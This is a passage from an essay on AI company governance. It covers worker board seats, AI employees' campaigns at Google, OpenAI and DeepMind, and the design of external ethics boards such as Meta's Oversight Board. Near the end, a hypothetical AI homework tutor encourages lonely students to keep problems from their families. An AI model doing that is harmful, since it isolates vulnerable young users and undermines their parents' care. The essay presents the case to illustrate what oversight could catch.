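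The Volkswagen emissions case is a harder test, because Volkswagen's workers had about as much power as any in Europe. They held 10 of the 20 seats on the supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, which often sided with them to protect jobs, held 2 of the shareholders' 10. A special law required a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a factory, so the workers could block either on their own.

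None of this stopped Volkswagen from cheating. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

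Some Volkswagen employees had known about the emissions-cheating software for years. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to a senior supervisor, who told them to carry on and not to get caught. There is no public evidence that the worker directors knew. The warning seems to have stopped with a manager, and worker directors cannot use their ten votes to stop a plan that the board never hears about.

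Outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's diesel emissions cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their results, published in 2014, led regulators to investigate.

It is hard to say what the worker directors would have done if an engineer had told them. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion and put many jobs at risk, so with hindsight the workers and the public had the same interest in stopping the cheating. That would have been less obvious in 2006, because diesel sales in America meant work for German factories and the people breathing the exhaust had no vote on Volkswagen's board.

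An earlier scandal at the same company shows that managers can also win over workers' representatives improperly. In 2005 it emerged that Volkswagen had paid for luxury trips and prostitutes for members of its works council, the elected body that represents staff in the workplace. Courts later convicted the personnel director, Peter Hartz, and the head of the works council, Klaus Volkert, who had also sat on the supervisory board.

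Volkswagen is only one company, and firms without worker directors cheat too. Cummins, an American engine maker whose shareholders elect the whole board, agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over claims that it had fitted similar devices to truck engines. So the Volkswagen case doesn't show that worker directors make misconduct more likely, only that a company can deliberately deceive people for years, and harm many outside it, even when workers hold half the board seats.

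### What carries over to AI companies

The German thresholds would fit AI developers badly because they depend on the number of employees. An independent developer with 400 staff could train a very powerful model without having to give its workers any board seats, while a supermarket chain with 3,000 staff would have to give them half. The 1976 Act also exempts companies that "directly and essentially" pursue scientific aims. A developer that sells subscriptions would probably not qualify, but a pure research laboratory might. A law aimed at AI risk would need a different trigger, such as the computing power a company uses for training.

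Pay is less of a concern than it was in the European debate, because engineers at the leading AI developers are already highly paid. Their shares are a bigger problem, and the European studies don't cover how employees with large shareholdings would use a board seat. Finnish employee representatives told Harju and colleagues that they mainly wanted what people who depend on a wage want, which was good working conditions and no layoffs.

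The finding on investment also has different implications for AI companies. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the supervisory board of Siemens, said codetermination aims to safeguard the company for the long term through investment and innovation. That probably means new machinery and secure jobs at a German manufacturer, but it could mean more chips and larger models at an AI developer. Worker directors who behaved as they do in Germany might therefore speed up the work that safety-minded colleagues want to slow down.

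American companies have a single board, so an employee director would help set strategy as well as supervise the people who carry it out. That director should get better information than a German worker director does. Norway is a closer model because Nordic companies also usually have one board, but Blandhol and colleagues studied pay, not how boards make decisions. Finnish companies also have single boards, but their worker representatives mostly sit on other bodies and can't vote on dismissing the chief executive.

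European worker directors also have support from unions, which find candidates, organise elections and, in Germany, train the winners. According to Jäger and colleagues, the few historical experiments with worker participation in the United States died out when managers lost interest and no union resisted. A lone employee director at an AI developer would need a substitute for that support, perhaps a staff association with its own lawyer and a budget that managers can't cut.

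### Would better information matter more in AI?

Information sharing is the best-supported benefit of worker representation, and it may well be more useful at an AI company than at a Finnish manufacturer. Directors can roughly understand what a factory makes by visiting it, but they can't watch everything a model does in testing, and few could interpret the raw results. Test results also go out of date quickly because the next version of the model may behave differently, so a worker who can explain a strange result to the board before launch is more useful than a report that arrives afterwards.

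The Finnish gains came mostly without votes, so a developer could also give staff a place in the meetings where managers discuss releases without changing who controls the company. Managers might welcome this. One Finnish representative told Harju and colleagues that members of the management group sought out conversations because they felt cut off from the employees. In the 1992 survey, 78% of managers reported that representation had improved cooperation with staff.

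The first argument against employee board seats is that in Finland much of the information went from managers to staff. Another representative said, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided." Explaining a planned reorganisation to the workforce may well raise productivity, but it doesn't warn a board about a dangerous product.

AI developers may also resemble the European workplaces where formal representation added little because people already talked to each other. Many of their researchers can write directly to an executive, and those with rare skills can threaten to leave. If the chief executive already knows about a fault and has decided to accept the risk, hearing about it from an employee director won't change much, unless the other directors didn't know.

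Which case is stronger probably depends on why the board lacks the information. If a test result is stuck in a long chain of busy managers who have nothing to hide, a worker on the board could do a lot to help it get through, and the Finnish study gives some reason to expect this. The European evidence is much less encouraging when a manager wants to keep the result from the board. Volkswagen's supervisory board had ten worker representatives, but as far as anyone has shown, none of the company's engineers told them about the emissions cheating.

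## What have AI employees achieved without board seats?

Unlike German workers, staff at AI companies have no legal right to vote for directors, so they have relied on petitions, leaks, resignations and, once, a threat by almost an entire workforce to leave. They have pushed Google to give up a Pentagon contract, got OpenAI's chief executive reinstated and cost a political group a $25 million donation. But Google later abandoned the most important promise it had made to its staff, and Google and OpenAI both signed new military contracts in 2026 despite staff opposition.

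### Why companies listen to researchers

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed AI workers' success in several disputes to their bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose by failing to agree. Few people could do their jobs, so they were hard to replace. The products needed constant maintenance, so a company couldn't withstand a long stoppage. Staff were also willing to quit. In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

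Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made a similar point in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes. He advised researchers to "vote with their feet", because there weren't enough of them. The shortage has since worsened, and recruiting battles in 2025 pushed some researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Researchers also know what the company is building, which is why leaks did so much damage in 2018. Most other staff are much easier to replace, and data labellers have almost none of the researchers' power.

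Belfield expected a growing supply of graduates to be the main threat to AI workers' leverage, but automation now looks like a bigger one. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that researchers who succeed in automating their own work will be the first to lose their leverage. A strike hurts a company only if work stops. If AI agents write the code and run most of the experiments, a few managers might keep a project going while a hundred researchers strike. Some researchers already worry about this, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

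Employees' inside knowledge should give them leverage for longer than their scarcity does. Even a heavily automated AI developer will need some people to check what its models do, and any of them could still warn a colleague or a journalist. But if only 20 people know about a fault, the company will find it much easier to work out who talked.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's role in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and several people resigned. In June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. It also published its AI principles, in which it pledged not to develop weapons, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

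Maven continued after Google left. The defence software company Palantir took over the work, according to Lovely, and the US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The protest spared Google's engineers from work they objected to, but it probably did much less for the people the drones were watching.

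Alphabet removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the change. Lovely recounts that when Hassabis was asked whether he had compromised in order to keep pursuing advanced AI, he said no and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty. The pledge had lasted nearly seven years, which is fairly long for a voluntary promise, but Google did not need its employees' consent to end it.

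By then many staff had less leverage, which current and former employees blame on cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Many staff could lose leverage despite the huge pay packages because layoffs weaken an ordinary software engineer far more than a leading AI researcher.

In 2018, two Google employees circulated a letter against Dragonfly, the censored search engine. In an email at the time, quoted by Belfield, they wrote that relying on individual staff to organise against each new project "amounts to unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

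### The 2023 revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who quit in protest.

Staff posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" across social media, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman might be one of the last original founders* (2024). Within three days of Altman's firing, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman and resigned. Microsoft had offered all of the employees jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to fire Altman. Five days after the firing, OpenAI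 announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had removed him. He was still chief executive in 2026.

OpenAI's staff forced out most of the company's directors within a week, in the clearest case of AI employees overruling a board. The case is uncomfortable for anyone who expects employees to speak for the public, because the directors owed their duty to a mission of making AI benefit humanity.

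Money is the most obvious motive. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Some employees stood to lose millions of dollars. Microsoft had also said it would match their pay, which made the threat to leave easier to carry out. But nobody has published a comparison of signatures with shareholdings, so it is unknown whether those with the most to lose were the most eager to sign.

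Many staff also liked Altman and felt loyal to him and to one another, and refusing to sign would have been awkward once most colleagues had signed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, later said that staff had come to believe the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that some were afraid of retaliation if they opposed him.

The board's conduct gave employees another reason to sign the letter. It never told staff what Altman had been less than candid about, and the signers complained that the directors had produced no evidence for their allegations. An employee who cared only about the public could reasonably have signed, believing that a board that destroys a leading AI company without explaining why is not protecting anyone. More than 90% of staff signed, so many of the people who worked on safety must have signed too. A law firm that reviewed the firing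 for the new board later concluded that it followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

The letter from OpenAI employees demanded that the directors resign. Staff mainly concerned about the public might have been expected to ask for an independent investigation before deciding whether the board should go. But some employees later gave up good jobs over safety. Jan Leike, who led the team working on the control of very advanced AI, left in May 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" first.

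Most employees probably had a mix of these motives, and those with valuable shares had a financial reason to find the board's explanation unconvincing. The revolt is therefore strong evidence that staff can defeat a board, but we can infer little from it about what they would do if the public's interest clearly conflicted with their own.

### The 2026 letters on military use

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

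The letter began with 176 signatures from Google, which had about 187,000 employees, and 47 from OpenAI, which had thousands, according to Lee (2026). Nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI eventually signed it. Over 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was working on a Pentagon contract with the same safeguards that Anthropic wanted, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

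The Pentagon then stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it would supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified systems. The company says it has many of the same worries about safety as Anthropic, but critics cited in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) object that its contract still lets the military do a great deal, including monitoring Americans.

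At Google, more than 600 employees signed another letter, asking Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google signed an agreement anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". A Google spokeswoman said the company still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

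The tactic that worked against Maven failed eight years later, perhaps partly because a smaller share of employees supported it. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and about 3.5% of them supported the Maven letter, whereas the best-supported letter of 2026 had the support of about 0.5% of employees. Headcount is a crude measure of employees' leverage, though, because a hundred researchers who train Gemini could do more damage by leaving than a thousand people in advertising sales.

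Refusing had also become riskier. Google gave up only one contract in 2018, but in 2026 the Pentagon ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had also shown that it could replace a supplier within hours. The 600 signatures were not enough to make the project too costly to continue, which a DeepMind researcher told Nolan had always been the source of employees' leverage.

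The letters also complicate the idea that employees represent the public, since no voter had chosen the signatories and they opposed what an elected government wanted. They could reply that people need protection from mass surveillance whoever is in power. That is a good argument for limits on surveillance, but it doesn't show that AI researchers should set them. The signatories did, however, have little to gain financially from turning away a large customer.

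### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff turned to a union. Their campaign began when Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said that management had ignored petitions signed by hundreds of people, and that questions at company meetings got only "non-answers".

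In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, which means that an employer agrees to negotiate with a union on behalf of a group of workers. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, jointly requested recognition covering about 1,000 people.

Only DeepMind employees who had already joined the CWU took part in the vote, so Google was right to object that "there has been no vote to unionize", although Lovely and several news outlets had reported one. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) describes "unprecedented numbers" joining but gives no total. If, say, 200 of the 1,000 staff were members and all of them voted, 98% would be 196 people, or about a fifth of the workforce.

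The organisers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. In WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, an employee said staff would probably also seek some assurance about layoffs caused by automation.

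A right to refuse would protect an engineer who had a moral objection to working on a targeting system, but Google could assign the work to a willing colleague. An ethics body could examine the contract itself.

#### From refusal to arbitration

On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which both sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

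The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. If staff vote yes, Google must respect the result. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account, puts the number of staff at 1,200 and reports that a simple majority of those voting would be enough. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote.

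#### What a union could negotiate

Even if Google recognised the unions, their main demands would fall outside the negotiations. The unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Business strategy and corporate governance are out of scope, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Google would have to negotiate over a pay rise, but it could decline to discuss ending its contract with the Israeli government or setting up an ethics body. DeepMind is already arguing that staff have no right to bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on, according to Steinhorn.

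Google could agree to a wider agenda, and the organisers think they can give it reason to. They have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly while continuing the rest of their jobs. British law generally protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work, so a strike for the right to refuse an assignment would probably have a stronger claim to protection than one against a military contract.

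Recognition would still give staff an organisation that Google has to deal with and cannot dissolve, which they don't have now. Google employees in the United States have had a union since 2021. The union has won agreements for Google's contractors, but Alphabet doesn't recognise it for collective bargaining. The London organisers hope that staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's British offices will copy them. By early December 2026 the campaign had won talks and probably a ballot, but Google had not given up any of the contracts.

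### Brockman's political donations

OpenAI employees had more success with the politics of their president, Greg Brockman, who had returned with Altman in 2023. Brockman and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. The couple had paid half by spring 2026.

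In May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to Leading the Future at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI said in a post on 1 June that no outside political group spoke for it, and criticised Leading the Future's tactics. Employees also warned on the company's internal messaging system that the donations were hurting its reputation and might drive talented people to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), summarising messages leaked to the news site Semafor.

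By September the Brockmans had backed out of the second $25 million. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). This is one of the few cases in which an executive's stated reason closely matches the staff's complaints.

The group kept the first $25 million. In October it was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's June post did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, or that the head of an affiliated non-profit had described OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money.

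OpenAI gave up little with this concession, since the money belonged to the Brockmans and no product was at stake. Losing researchers to Anthropic would have hurt the company far more than the donation helped it. Still, the episode reflects well on the employees, who campaigned against a group trying to prevent strict regulation even though such regulation could reduce OpenAI's profits and the value of their shares.

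### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

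An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

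Nothing public shows that employees caused these changes, and many executives have similar worries. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what staff can win when managers disagree with them.

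The November warnings are better evidence about motives. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and employees who held them had good reason not to alarm investors. Some spoke anyway, though anonymously. But two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think, and the most worried people are the most likely to talk to a journalist.

Some researchers have moved to Anthropic or OpenAI to get shares before a stock market listing, and Amodei has reportedly said he worried that new recruits were coming for the money and not the mission. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic claimed in Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, a vote of all staff might elect a less cautious director than a vote of senior researchers would.

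### The cost of speaking out

The ability to leave gives employees less influence if they can't explain why they left. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. The agreements also forbade anyone to reveal that the clause existed. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause but should have. The company promised to change the documents, according to the Russian magazine Afisha Daily.

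DeepMind's contracts for researchers ban them from disparaging the company for life. Sofia Liguori, a former researcher who had joined the union campaign, made the contract public after resigning over what she saw as a lack of human oversight in DeepMind's military work. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier developer with a clause as strict. DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts, so her disclosure may have achieved as much on this point as months of union talks.

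Employees who protest can lose their jobs. In 2024, Google dismissed 28 employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Lovely puts the total at 50, which matches reports of a second round of dismissals. Google said the protesters had occupied offices and disrupted colleagues' work. Some of the dismissed employees complained to the US labour board that Google had punished them for lawful protest. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has led to a similar dispute over the company's reasons.

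Companies need to protect trade secrets, and no employer has to tolerate an occupation of its offices. But outsiders and colleagues deciding whether to speak up can rarely tell whether a company dismissed someone for misconduct or for dissent. Many of those colleagues therefore stay anonymous, as most of the DeepMind organisers have. This protects them but makes it hard for a board or the public to judge how much they know.

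### What would a board seat add?

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a place in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, "or even on the Alphabet board". An employee director could raise military contracts, safety and governance, all of which Google can keep out of union talks. The director could also object to a contract before the company signed it, without waiting for a leak.

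An employee board seat wouldn't have helped much with Maven. Google's first contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, and the board of a company as large as Alphabet doesn't normally review deals that small. An employee director would have needed a rule that all military work goes to the board, whatever its value. DeepMind's London staff would also have little say in choosing the director, because they make up only about 0.5% of Google's workforce. The winner of a company-wide election might come from cloud sales and welcome government customers.

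At OpenAI in 2023, a seventh director chosen by staff could not have saved Altman's job alone, because the four votes against him would still have been a majority. But this director could have told the others how staff were likely to react. Having seen the evidence, the director might also have persuaded staff that the board had serious reasons, even if those reasons had to stay confidential. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had no one whom staff trusted enough to do this. However, a director elected by that workforce might also have warned Altman before the board acted.

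Employees with a board seat would still need the threat to leave. If most of the board wants a contract, an employee director can do little more than warn that researchers will quit, and that warning will matter less as AI takes over more of the research. Staff who want a seat therefore have reason to demand it soon, while a refusal would still hurt the company. They also have reason to insist on having it written into the company's charter, so that managers can't drop it as easily as Google's managers dropped the weapons pledge.

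## How can an external ethics board be designed?

The Google DeepMind staff who want a union have also asked for an independent ethics body. If Google agreed, it would have to decide what the body does, who sits on it and whether it can stop anything. In a 2023 paper, Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier sorted these decisions into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They judged each option by how well it would protect large numbers of people from serious harm, leaving aside damage to the company's reputation. Few AI companies had such boards, so the paper relies on reasoning and some examples and does not test which design works best.

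### What the board should do

An ethics board can advise the directors, oversee releases and research publications, help assess the risks of particular models, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. One board could do several of these jobs.

Schuett and colleagues see a model's release as a decisive moment because the company can still hold the model back. The ethics board might recommend offering it only through the company's own servers, where the company can check who is using it and cut them off. Advising directors on strategy could influence much earlier decisions, such as which research to pursue or whether to work with the military, but only if the directors are willing to listen.

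A company's risk team may also work less carefully if it expects the ethics board to catch its mistakes. This would be dangerous if the board has time for only a quick look. The ethics board would add little by reviewing the company's risk management in general if an internal audit department already does this, and most of the board's members would lack the expertise.

The whistleblowing role is probably worth including in any design. An engineer who finds a serious flaw could report it to the ethics board without sending secrets to a journalist, and the board could take it to the directors. These reports would also give the board information that managers don't control. The paper calls this role very promising but warns that a badly handled case could easily make things worse.

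### Inside or outside the company

An internal ethics board is a committee of employees. Its members hear about problems early and know whom to ask, but senior managers can disband the board, and members who object to a profitable product may damage their careers.

An external board is usually a separate legal entity, such as a non-profit, that has a contract with the company. Its members have less to fear from managers. It could also work for several companies and learn from all of them, if rivals trusted it with their secrets. But outsiders take longer to understand how a company works. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to agree to a strong external board, because it would take power away from them.

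### Who sits on it, and who chooses them

The boards listed in the paper had between 7 and 22 members. A large board can handle more cases and include a wider range of people, while a small one reaches agreement more easily. Most boards would need technical, ethical and legal expertise. Directors may take senior or famous members more seriously, but such people rarely have time to read test results.

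The founding members matter most, because one disputed appointment can end a board before it starts work, as happened at Google in 2019. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should choose the founding members. The board should then choose its own new members, so that the company can't gradually fill it with allies. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and no member should be removed for how they voted.

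Letting board members choose new members keeps the company out of those appointments, but it doesn't do much to broaden the board. If the first members are eight professors, they will probably choose more professors. Outside organisations could fill some of the seats instead. For a medical product, a patients' association and a doctors' professional body might each name one member, with no company veto. The company would still decide which organisations to ask, though, and those organisations have their own interests.

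The case for including affected groups is that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most, and that a more varied board is more likely to notice unfamiliar risks. This argument is most convincing when a product affects an identifiable group. For example, someone who has lived on disability benefits will know what a wrongly stopped payment does to a household, but a machine learning expert may not. But a general-purpose model affects almost everyone, so no board of 12 could represent all its users, and a single member from a marginalised community might have to speak for millions of people who disagree with one another.

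Consulting people is easier to arrange than giving them a board seat, but people who are only consulted don't get the confidential papers or a vote. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a few permanent seats for people from outside the industry and pay to consult the people a particular product affects.

### How its decisions could bind the company

Voting rules can determine how much a board does. Suppose an 11-member board needs two thirds of all its members, or eight votes, to delay a product. If three members are travelling and one has a conflict of interest, the remaining seven can't delay it even if they all agree. The board also needs the right to call an emergency meeting without the company's permission.

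The simplest way to make the board's decisions binding is a contract in which the company promises to follow them, perhaps with a financial penalty if it doesn't. But Schuett and colleagues argue that the board still can't force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract. If following a decision meant a 60-day delay that cost the company $180 million, a $50 million penalty wouldn't deter it from breaking the contract. Their view is perhaps a little too pessimistic, because courts sometimes order a party to keep its promise, but such an order would be of little use if it came after the company had released a dangerous model.

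The company's charter could give the ethics board stronger powers. Delaware law allows a charter to give some of the directors' powers to other people. If the charter required the ethics board's consent for a release, managers who went ahead without it would be exceeding their authority as well as breaking a promise. Outsiders who take on directors' powers also take on the matching duties, which could put off volunteers. The directors and shareholders could later change the clause, unless that also required the ethics board's consent.

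A board set up as a separate legal entity can hold money, hire staff and sue if the company breaks the contract, but this status alone gives it no power over the company.

Finally, the ethics board could have the right to appoint one or more of the company's directors, which the paper mentions only as a possible extension. Those directors would see confidential documents and vote on hiring the chief executive, but they would face the same limits as employee directors. Anthropic's trust has a stronger version of this right.

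### Money and information

A board may cost almost nothing or tens of millions of dollars a year. A company that funds its board directly can threaten to withdraw the money, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that receives several years' money in advance. Board members can reasonably go unpaid only if their duties are light, because few qualified people can work 20 hours a week without pay.

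Information is harder for the board to secure than money, because a company can leave out a bad result or bury it in a long document without telling an outright lie. The board therefore needs several sources. Managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, while internal auditors and outside testers are likely to be more objective. A right to demand documents and interview staff privately would also help, and would be much easier to obtain during contract negotiations than after a dispute had started.

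### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the best-developed example of an external board. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and can't take the money back. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and pays the board members. Meta chose a few of the first members, who helped to select others, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), members now vote on new candidates, and the individual trustees formally appoint them. The trustees, whom Meta still selects, can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

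Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* describes a case in which Meta had left up a deepfake video of a local politician in Britain. The board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision. In a standard case, a panel of five members studies the post, and one of them must come from the region it mainly affects. The whole board then reviews the panel's draft decision. Meta has seven days to carry out the final decision, unless doing so could break the law. It should also act on identical posts in a similar context if it can.

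Meta's Oversight Board can only advise on policy. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to agree. In March 2026, the board reviewed Meta's plan to expand Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, outside the United States. It recommended leaving out or delaying countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or major elections ahead (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). By September, Meta was planning to test the system in 16 Latin American countries. The board warned of the risks again but could not stop the test, as the German financial news site FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported.

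Much of Meta's business is outside the Oversight Board's reach, including the ranking of the news feed and political advertising, according to *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*. In its early years the board decided only 12 to 16 cases a year. Meta can also refuse a request for information if it decides the board doesn't reasonably need it.

The Meta Oversight Board's "binding" rulings have force only while Meta accepts them, because the board's charter provides no way to enforce them, as Douek (2024) notes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. Meta has kept its promise to follow the rulings, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its own first five years. But obeying an order to restore a cartoon costs Meta almost nothing, so this record is weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to postpone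 a model worth billions of dollars.

The trust protects money that Meta has already paid but can't make Meta pay more. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added only $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, might stop after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. The board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had promised to keep sending difficult cases.

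The board would also like to work for AI companies, which would make it less dependent on Meta. In July 2026 it published tests of how ten AI models might restrict free expression, but no other company has publicly shown interest in using it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Such work would also require changes to the board's legal documents, and Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Meta would allow that.

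### One product, two boards

Suppose a company has built an AI homework tutor for teenagers. The tutor remembers earlier conversations and can message students without being prompted. The company wants to launch it on 1 September, when schools reopen.

Suppose a company that makes an AI tutor has an advisory board of eight unpaid members. On 20 August, after selling the tutor to 40 school districts, the company sends the board a 90-page file on it. One member, a child psychologist, reads on page 61 that testers tried only single conversations, although students will use the tutor for months. She asks for a longer trial. The company thanks her, adds a helpline number and launches on time. In November, parents discover that the tutor has been encouraging lonely students to keep problems from their families. The psychologist can resign, but the confidentiality agreement that all the members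 signed prevents her from explaining why.

More distinguished members probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. The company had already promised the tutor to schools, and the board had no power to do anything that would hurt the company more than disappointing them. The board did get the company to include the helpline number, which was easy to do and might help somebody.

Now suppose a trust pays the board's members and the company must notify them 60 days before each launch. They can publish their findings and delay a launch by up to 90 days. The company notifies them on 3 July. They hire testers, who simulate six weeks of use by 200 students. In 11 cases the AI tutor tells the student to hide a problem from their parents. The board votes for a delay, the company retrains the tutor, and schools get a safer version in October.

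In January the company replaces the tutor's model with a newer one. Its lawyers call this an update, not a launch, so nobody notifies the board, and the old behaviour returns. The company could also have avoided the delay in September by calling the launch a "trial" and inviting a million students. The contract should therefore cover any change of model and any trial above, say, 10,000 users. Even then, it might not cover a powerful model that only the company's own staff use.

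Better drafting wouldn't solve every problem. The company could still launch an unsafe tutor after 90 days, leaving the board with only the power to publish. While the board held the tutor back, some schools might buy a rival product that nobody had tested. And a company that had lost a school year's sales might stop funding the trust.

### Are ethics boards mainly for show?

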